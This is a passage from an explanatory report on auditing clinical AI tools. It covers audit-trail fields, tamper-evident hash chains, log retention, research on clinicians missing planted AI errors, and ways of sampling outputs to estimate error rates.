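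| Model version | The model, its instructions and its settings | Which other notes may contain the same error |
| What the reviewer saw | The draft as it appeared on screen, with any warnings | Whether the doctor had a fair chance to notice |
| Edits | Every difference between the draft and the signed note | Whether the software or the doctor introduced 50 mg |
| Final action | The filed note and any resulting prescription | Whether the error reached treatment |
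| Times and people | Who opened and signed the draft, and when | Whether someone could still have stopped the prescription |

The Clinical Harness would log most of this, along with every guardrail that fired and what later happened to the patient. ClinGuard would also record the options it rejected, the reasons, and the exact version of the checking software. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an AI agent that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can use that record to approve, change or reject a proposed order. After a missed diagnosis, colleagues could review it stage by stage, as they do at a conference on deaths and complications. The evaluation of Decision2Care was retrospective, so it remains unclear how clinicians would use the record.

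The easiest field to miss is perhaps what the reviewer saw. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) argues that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode an AI but not what was on the screen. Another contributor, Royce Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct this later unless the software captured it at the time. The same is true of whether the clinician could still have stopped the action. These are forum users' opinions, and Phiri promotes a framework for such records, but the point is sound. If the scribe's window displayed only the first ten lines of the draft, a log of the full text would make the doctor look more careless than he was.

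A detailed log also makes it easier to repair the software. One clinician complained that when a patient described her father's psychiatric illness, Hyperscribe recorded the illness as hers. The developers traced the error to the stage that converts the transcript into instructions, rewrote the prompt for that stage and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. They could do this because Hyperscribe can log the prompts, responses, timing and model settings at every stage. At Duke, the logs let Scout's developers work out which users a faulty prompt may have affected.

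In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a hospital group that discovers a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. In many of these cases, the clinician had used an AI to draft the visit note. The safety team needs to know which version of the AI was running, which template produced the follow-up plans and how often clinicians accepted the plans almost unchanged. They argue that in many organisations these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

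A common format such as FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health data, could help. It includes one type of entry for who did what and when, and another for where a piece of data came from. But makers of health-record software implement FHIR differently, so a hospital with several AI tools may still have to match the entries by hand. Even a complete trail gives only the order of events. If the doctor opened the transcript and still signed for 50 mg, the log would not show why.

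### How chained hashes reveal tampering

An audit record is useful in a dispute only if people can trust that nobody has changed it. A *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, helps with this. The same data always give the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. In a *hash chain*, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash.

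Suppose the log of the steroid note has three entries. Real hashes are much longer than the four characters here.

| Entry | Content | Hash | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, scribe drafts "prednisolone 50 mg" | 4a1c | Entry 1 and a fixed starting value |
| 2 | 10:05, doctor opens the draft | 9e77 | Entry 2 and 4a1c |
| 3 | 10:06, doctor signs "prednisolone 50 mg" | d203 | Entry 3 and 9e77 |

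Someone who wants to protect the scribe's manufacturer might change the first entry to 15 mg to make it look as if the doctor introduced the error. An auditor who recalculates the first hash would then get 71fb instead of 4a1c and discover the change. If the forger also replaced the stored 4a1c with 71fb, the second hash would no longer match, because the computer calculated it from 4a1c. Replacing the second hash would cause the same mismatch in the third.

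But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes. The new chain is consistent and ends in a different hash, such as 58d6. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, d203, elsewhere can tell that the log has changed. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the forger removes the third entry, the first two still match, and the doctor appears never to have signed.

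Replaying the chain can reveal an altered record, but it cannot reveal that records are missing from the end of the log without a reference point outside the log. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit and describes a small test in which the software detected a change to the first of four records and refused to add any more. Wu and colleagues agree about the limit and propose regularly sending the latest hash to an outside witness. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what replaying the chain can do when they write that it confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log.

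Hashes therefore reveal tampering, but preventing it requires controls such as storage that nobody can overwrite and limits on who can access it. Wu and colleagues call for write-once storage and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. Duke's security reviewers found that Scout's audit logs needed to be independently verifiable, so the developers sent them to the health system's protected log index. None of these measures corrects an entry that was false from the start, such as a record of a warning that the software never displayed.

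Checking a chain is cheap. ClinGuard verified 100,000 entries in under a second, so a hospital could check its logs every night.

### Logs that expire before the record

Hospitals must keep medical records much longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs. German law requires ten years after treatment ends, NHS guidance in England sets eight years for most adult hospital records, and American hospitals that take part in Medicare have to keep theirs for at least five.

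High doses of steroids weaken bones over time. If the patient breaks a hip after two years on the wrong dose, the signed note will still exist, but the evidence that the scribe introduced the error may be gone.

The hospital could keep the draft, the edits, the model version, the names and the times for as long as it keeps the medical record, because they take little space. It could delete the audio sooner to protect privacy. If it kept only a hash of the audio, an investigator could confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody could recover the patient's words from the hash.

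### What logging costs

A log detailed enough to show whether doctors check AI outputs can also show how long each doctor spent on a draft, how often they disagreed with the software and how late they finished. Xu, Zhang and colleagues support logging AI outputs, model versions, doctors' changes and final orders. But they warn that extensive monitoring can amount to surveillance, threaten privacy, add work and encourage *defensive practice*, in which clinicians act to protect themselves from blame instead of doing what is best for the patient.

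A sepsis alert may fire for a patient the doctor thinks is well. If the doctor dismisses the alert and is wrong, the log contains a time-stamped override. If the doctor follows it and orders unnecessary antibiotics, the log shows that the doctor acted on a warning. Doctors may therefore protect themselves by following alerts they doubt, which could harm patients and make the software look more accurate than it is. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper by Xu, Zhang and colleagues is a perspective and has no data on how often it happens.

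Managers may also misread the time a doctor spends on an output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not show whether the doctor really reviewed the output. An experienced doctor can check a short note in seconds, while another may leave a draft open during a phone call. If a hospital set a minimum reading time, some doctors would wait for it to pass and then click.

Hospitals can also ask clinicians to explain their decisions in writing. One contributor to Phiri's discussion proposes recording the question, aim, limits and reasoning behind each human decision. If that took one minute for each of Scout's 80,465 tasks, Duke's staff would have spent about 1,340 hours on it. Many of them would probably start pasting in the same sentence. It makes more sense to log routine use automatically and ask for reasons only when a clinician overrides a high-risk warning.

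Logging also puts patients' privacy at risk, because a log of prompts, transcripts and drafts is a second copy of sensitive medical information. Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full text in a more restricted system. Hashing alone is weak protection for short entries. Unless the hospital mixes in a secret value, anyone who knows that a hash stands for a steroid dose can hash every likely dose and find the match.

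Clinicians are more likely to accept logging if they know in advance who can see the data and why. Scout's users agree that Duke may log their activity for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. This is clearer than silent monitoring, but it groups patient safety with product development. A hospital could go further by recording who opens the logs and barring managers from using them in routine performance reviews. It could not promise that the logs would never be used against a doctor, because a court or regulator may demand them after a patient is harmed. The logs could also help a doctor who did check the dose, or one whose hospital had scheduled too many patients to leave time for checking.

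## Do reviewing clinicians catch wrong outputs?

Signature gates, Texas's duty to review AI-created records, and NHS England's instruction to check every draft protect patients only if the reviewer notices errors. Researchers test this by giving clinicians wrong AI outputs, sometimes with planted errors, and counting how many they miss. Clinicians catch some of these errors and miss many. How many they catch seems to depend largely on their experience and how convincing the error looks.

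### Patient messages with planted errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians, who came from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed all four, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each one.

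Another summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Since 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, several must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counts every edit as a catch would therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch errors, which is one difficulty with using override rates in an audit.

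Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. This was a small simulation, and doctors may read more carefully when a real patient is at risk. But more than one draft in five was wrong, so a careful reader had many chances to become suspicious.

### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

A doctor checking an AI's diagnosis has usually formed an opinion of the case too, which makes a wrong diagnosis different from a wrong sentence in a message. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the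 researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty recommendations on three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with faulty recommendations was presumably larger.

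The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI support made participants about ten times as likely to make an accurate decision, while incorrect support pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

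*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing how doctors come to replace a correct answer with an AI's wrong one. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions about skin disease, first on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The researchers didn't plant any errors because CORA made enough without them.

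In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. The citations made a large difference:

- When no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions.
- When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive. A doctor who already doubted the first answer may have been more willing to see support for another. The result is still a problem for rules that rely on showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's fourth criterion does. Although a source link helps a reviewer who finds that the source doesn't support the answer, it can mislead one who thinks it does.

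Doctors' agreement with an AI can therefore reflect their deference to it as well as its accuracy.

Evidence from live care is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than chance. The doctors were probably not copying the AI's assessments wholesale, but the comparison does not show how many wrong assessments they caught.

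### Radiologists and false findings

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which produced the best-known figures on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

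Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial product and errors it had really made, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had invented the AI and chosen its mistakes. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak spots where an artery bulges. They read each scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm on half of the scans.

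| Readers | Rated the vessel certainly clear, without AI | Rated it certainly clear, with the false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Under a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false marks also led the least experienced readers to recommend more follow-up scans. But these readers found all the real aneurysms with the software and only 69% of them without it. All three groups read faster with AI, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

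Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This is a little direct evidence for the defensive practice that Xu, Zhang and colleagues warned about. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports similar behavior among residents in a breast-imaging simulation. When residents categorized an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the AI 19.4% of the time. An auditor who compared only the categories would have counted those cases as successful reviews.

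Many readers in the aneurysm study trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often readers accept such misses. Thirteen American physicians read 750 ultrasound images with and without software from the French company Sonio, which employs several members of the research team. With the software, they accepted 70% of its misses and about three quarters of its false alarms.

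The physicians would have missed some of that 70% even without automation bias, since they overlooked 46% of abnormal findings when they worked without AI. Whatever the cause, they did not catch most of the findings that the software had missed.

Specialists can also be right to overrule the software. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 situations and were right in 76. These figures exclude cases in which a wrong AI reading persuaded most of the group, so they don't show whether the radiologists disagreed often enough.

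### How much clinicians edit, and how long it takes

Outside experiments, hospitals rarely know how many errors an AI draft contained, so most field studies measure editing instead. In a pilot of an ambient scribe, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. The manufacturer's software had recorded the share of words changed for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so the rest may look different.

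Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, and family doctors changed 8.3%. This difference probably reflects habit and specialty as well as accuracy.

The content of the edits is more informative than their number, though *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that few studies have compared real drafts with the signed versions. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) sorts clinical edits into five types:

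- correcting a statement that conflicts with the information the AI had;
- adding something relevant that the draft left out;
- removing details that are true but unnecessary;
- making wording more specific, such as changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin";
- making a statement more or less certain.

Only the first two clearly repair a mistake. The same paper estimates that more than 45% of notes from 30,000 encounters contain at least one edit with no basis in the material the AI was given. For example, a doctor might add an examination finding that nobody said aloud. The scribe could not have included it, so the edit is not evidence that the doctor caught an error.

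Reviewers may also be focusing on the wrong parts of the note. Clinicians edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, which sets out the diagnosis and next steps, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. The clinicians interviewed also had billing and legal scrutiny in mind. But an audit of three commercial scribes, *One note in three* (2026), found that errors cluster in allergy and medication information, invented details of the patient's identity, and medical history written up as a physical examination. The two studies looked at different notes, so the mismatch is only suggestive.

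Review removes errors when it happens. *For the record*, a review of research on clinical voice technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. That software only transcribes, so a doctor checks the text against what was said. An AI scribe also summarises, so reviewers may catch fewer errors in its drafts.

Nobody has measured review time well. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates a much lower figure of about 45 seconds per note, based on the 3.1 hours it would take to read 248 draft notes at an average reading speed. That estimate allows for reading the draft once but not for checking it against the transcript. In the finished notes, doctors had added a median of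 50 words and deleted none.

AI-drafted messages can take up time even when nobody uses them. At a large New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the AI's drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across pilots in live care. Clinicians in those pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used.

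### How many errors reach the record

A hospital can estimate how many faulty outputs its reviewers miss by multiplying the number of outputs the AI produces, the share that contain an important error, and the share of those that reviewers fail to catch. In a hypothetical example, a clinic's AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes, and 50 of them (5%) contain an important error. If doctors catch 60% of the faulty notes, they correct 30, and the other 20 enter the record with the error.

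If the manufacturer then improves the scribe, doctors may read less closely because they rarely find a mistake, so the share of mistakes they catch could fall too. The size of that fall is an assumption here.

| Notes with an important error | Share that doctors catch | Errors caught | Errors that reach the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 40 in 1,000 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
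| 20 in 1,000 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, the record contains more errors even though the scribe makes fewer, because the scribe's accuracy rose modestly while the doctors' attention fell by more. If the scribe makes 20 errors in 1,000 notes, between 8 and 20 remain in the record, depending on how many the doctors catch. If it makes fewer than 20, the record has fewer errors than it did at the start, even if nobody reads the drafts.

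In a lung pathology trial where the AI was rarely wrong, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer, and lost accuracy by doing so, in only 12 observations (0.2%), according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). This supports improving the software first. However, the low rate reflects the software's accuracy as well as the pathologists' vigilance, so it does not show how they would cope if the software began to fail more often.

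Doctors also spend more time reading for each error they catch when errors are rare. At 45 seconds per note, reading 1,000 notes takes 12.5 hours. That is 25 minutes per catch if doctors catch 30 errors, and more than two hours if they catch six. Those hours might prevent more harm if spent elsewhere, though catching a single wrong dose may justify them.

The real share of faulty notes may be much higher than 5%. *One note in three* audited 565 notes that the three scribes had produced from the same 142 consultations, some of them scripted. AI models proposed possible errors, and two other models tried to refute the ones that seemed important, which left 31.3% of the notes with at least one confirmed failure. If 313 of 1,000 notes were faulty and doctors caught 60%, about 125 faulty notes would reach the record. If they caught only a third, as in the experiment with patient messages, about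 209 would. But the share of faulty notes ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the auditors applied, so a hospital must define an important error before it can use the formula.

### Which remedies have trial evidence

Randomised trials have directly tested confidence displays and explanations. The evidence on forced second looks and clinician training is less direct. As of late 2026, no known trial had tested having clinicians review only flagged outputs.

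*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result, from a trial of a confidence display. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

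The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of other families, not ChatGPT's own confidence. It should work well for planted errors that those models can recognise. If they all share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician sees a green light on a wrong answer and may trust it more as a result. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so a hospital cannot tell which of them helped.

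Explanations have a mixed record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the single diagnosis.

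Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage of showing the reasoning was no longer significant.

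Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its first choice 63% to 80% of the time when that choice was wrong. Doctors learn to write such lists to keep other possibilities in mind, but a list from a machine may give the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations, which show the image areas that influenced the AI's output, did not eliminate the effect.

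One way to force a second look is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The order may matter less than advocates of answering first hope. The physicians who used CORA all wrote down their own answers first, but still abandoned 15 of 23 correct ones when a citation seemed to support the AI.

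Another approach is to teach doctors to stop and reconsider. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that has the word "ineffectiveness" in its title. The trial concerned biases in diagnostic reasoning, before doctors had language models to defer to.

A hospital can also have another person do the second review. In breast screening, where two readers normally assess each mammogram, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI rather than a human. But final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because at the chosen threshold the AI flagged too many healthy women and the second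 readers did not correct enough of those errors.

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, and EU law already requires it. Doctors in the Pakistan trial remained vulnerable to wrong outputs after a 20-hour course, though the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the course helped. Clinical experience seems to protect better than a course, at least against false aneurysm marks. Hospitals cannot quickly produce reviewers with ten years of neuroradiology experience, but they can assign their riskiest outputs to the ones they have.

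Reviewing only flagged outputs would save the most time, but its safety depends on how many of the faulty ones the software flags. In the invented clinic, suppose the software flags 40 of the 50 faulty notes and doctors, with fewer notes to read, catch 90% of the errors in them. They correct 36 notes, and 14 errors reach the record, down from 20. If the software flags only 30 of the faulty notes, doctors correct 27 and 23 errors reach the record. Nobody reads the unflagged notes, so the clinic would not notice the difference unless it checked a sample of them. A more cautious approach would be for doctors to check the medication and allergy entries in every note and skim the rest.

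### Better than no AI at all?

A reviewer who misses errors may still provide better care with AI than without it. Doctors can also make mistakes without AI, such as writing 50 mg instead of 15 when typing notes from memory. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who saw CORA's answers changed 110 of their own from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In Morisset and colleagues' study, readers accepted most of the software's mistakes but detected 88.5% of abnormal findings with it, compared with 54.2% without it.

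Pooled evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without language models, but no outcome drew on more than a few of them.

| Outcome | Studies | Result with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
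| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

The interval for correct diagnoses is so wide that AI could be greatly reducing doctors' accuracy or greatly increasing it. The combined score improved significantly on average, but its *prediction interval*, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 31.65 points worse to 41.42 points better. A hospital cannot assume that it would see the average benefit. Documentation improved in quality, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors.

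A larger analysis gives a more precise estimate on a narrower question, whether language models improve physicians' diagnoses. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a small but fairly consistent improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.29. Both analyses stopped collecting studies in June 2025, and most of the models in those studies are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should increase the benefit, but the physicians using them have not similarly improved.

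Accurate models also raise the harder question of whether the reviewer adds anything. In a 2024 trial that Toma and Yusupov describe, doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports a similar pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies, but on average they did slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

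An August 2026 article in JAMA concludes from such results that physician supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy, partly because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Medical Economics reports the argument more bluntly, saying that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse.

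This argument is serious for well-defined tasks with a checkable answer. It is weaker for the steroid note, because the doctor heard the patient say "fifteen" and the language model had only a faulty transcript. Written test cases give the doctor and the model the same information, which removes one of the main reasons to have a reviewer. Average scores also weight all errors equally, but a reviewer who spoils two minor answers and stops one dangerous prescription may do more good than harm.

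Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from *synergy*, in which a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, and regard synergy as the more demanding goal. Evidence that AI helps doctors on average supports using it, but does not show that doctors catch its errors. To show that, a hospital needs its own estimate of how often its doctors catch errors from the tool it uses, in the time they have for review.

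## How do hospitals audit outputs in everyday use?

A hospital has to re-check some of the outputs its reviewers accepted to learn how many wrong ones they missed. In such an audit, staff choose a set of outputs, compare each with a reference, classify the errors, act on what they find, and then measure again.

In the clinic where the scribe turned 15 mg of prednisolone into 50 mg, an auditor might take 300 signed notes from the past month and listen to the recording of each visit. The auditor would compare each recording with the draft to find the scribe's error rate, and with the signed note to see which errors the doctors missed or introduced. The auditor would class the steroid dose as a transcription error that could cause serious harm, and a misspelt street name as a harmless one. The clinic might then have the software show each dose beside the words it came from, and audit another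 300 notes later to see whether wrong doses have become rarer.

The reference that auditors compare outputs against is often the weakest part of the cycle. If it is a recording, the clinic may already have deleted it. An auditor can check an image flag against the radiologist's final report, but if the radiologist followed a false flag, the report will agree with it. People also make mistakes that the AI didn't cause. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital charts, in which human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and staff doing the same task. They recommend *adjudication*, in which someone examines each discrepancy and decides which answer was right.

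Hospitals can also fail to act on what their monitoring finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that is intended to prevent this. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the figure changes, and what that person should do.

### Three ways to choose the sample

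A hospital can pick outputs at random, concentrate on risky ones, or wait for someone to complain.

| Method | Which outputs staff check | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every output has the same chance of selection | Gives an unbiased error rate for all outputs | Rarely includes rare errors or small patient groups |
| Risk-weighted | More of the outputs where an error is likelier or more harmful | Finds more important errors per hour of work | Depends on a good guess about where the risk lies |
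| Complaint-triggered | Outputs that a user or patient has reported | Can reveal serious problems that nobody thought to look for | Misses every error that nobody noticed or reported |

Complaints cover very little of what a tool produces. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examines a language-model tool inside the health records of an academic medical centre. Users could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Resident doctors used the tool often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. A hospital that investigated only the thumbs-down answers would therefore learn more about nurses' problems than residents', and would miss wrong answers that looked right to users.

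The same ratings could help with risk-weighting. Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the tool answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Its inputs were the question, the user's role and department, and the language model that would respond. Given one rejected answer and one accepted answer, it assigned the higher risk to the rejected one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They intended the score for warnings and refusals to answer, but a hospital could use it to decide which outputs to audit.

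But users also reject correct answers that are too long or miss the point, and they may accept a wrong dose in a fluent summary. Auditors using a score trained on these ratings would check the outputs that annoy users, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. For the scribe, a cruder rule might work better, such as checking more notes that mention steroids, insulin or blood thinners.

A hospital that checks risky outputs more often has to correct for this when it calculates the overall error rate. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, of which 1,000 mention a high-risk drug. Auditors check 200 of those 1,000 and find errors in 10 (5%). They check 100 of the other 9,000 and find an error in one (1%). Dividing the 11 faulty notes by the 300 checked gives 3.7%, which is too high. The right estimate is 5% of 1,000 plus 1% of 9,000, or 140 faulty notes in 10,000, which is 1.4%.

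### What 300 clean notes can prove

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious errors, the AI scribe may still be making some, but the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they occur in no more than about 1% of notes. If the true rate were 1%, each note would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean notes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely.

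For a sample of *n* clean outputs, the upper bound *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Outputs checked, none with an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

Stanford University (2026) reports that physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays and found some omissions. In a random sample of that size, an error that never appeared could still affect 3% of all summaries. Finding one serious error in 300 notes raises the upper bound on the true rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To bring the bound back to 1%, the auditor would need about 474 notes with only one error among them.

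Even a 1% error rate is far too high for the worst mistakes. Suppose a hospital produces 200,000 notes a year and one in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose. That is 20 dangerous notes a year, but a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, auditors would need to check about 30,000 notes, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Complaints, targeted checks of high-dose prescriptions, and fixed rules that stop implausible doses can catch errors this rare with less work.

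Small patient groups raise a similar problem. If 2% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 300 notes will include about six of theirs. Even if all six have no errors, the true error rate for these patients could still be as high as 39%. (This figure comes from the full equation because the rule of three is too rough for a sample this small.) A random sample would need about 15,000 notes to include 300 from this group. The hospital can instead draw 300 notes directly from visits with an interpreter and report that group separately.

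*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at two NHS trusts that planned to sample at least 383 chest X-rays for each category, such as patients under 60 or inpatients. That is roughly the number needed to estimate a percentage to within five points either way. One X-ray could count towards several categories, which kept the total manageable.

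The rule of three also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60% and find none in 300 notes, the true error rate could still be about 1.7%. And the rule assumes that the notes are independent of one another. If all 300 come from two doctors who speak clearly and see similar patients, the hospital learns little about the other doctors' notes.

### Why a low override rate proves little

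A low override rate, meaning that reviewers reject or change few outputs, may occur because the AI is accurate or because the reviewers are inattentive. Two hypothetical hospitals with the same override rate show how much this difference matters.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 18 | 10 |
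| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs that reach care | 2 | 90 |

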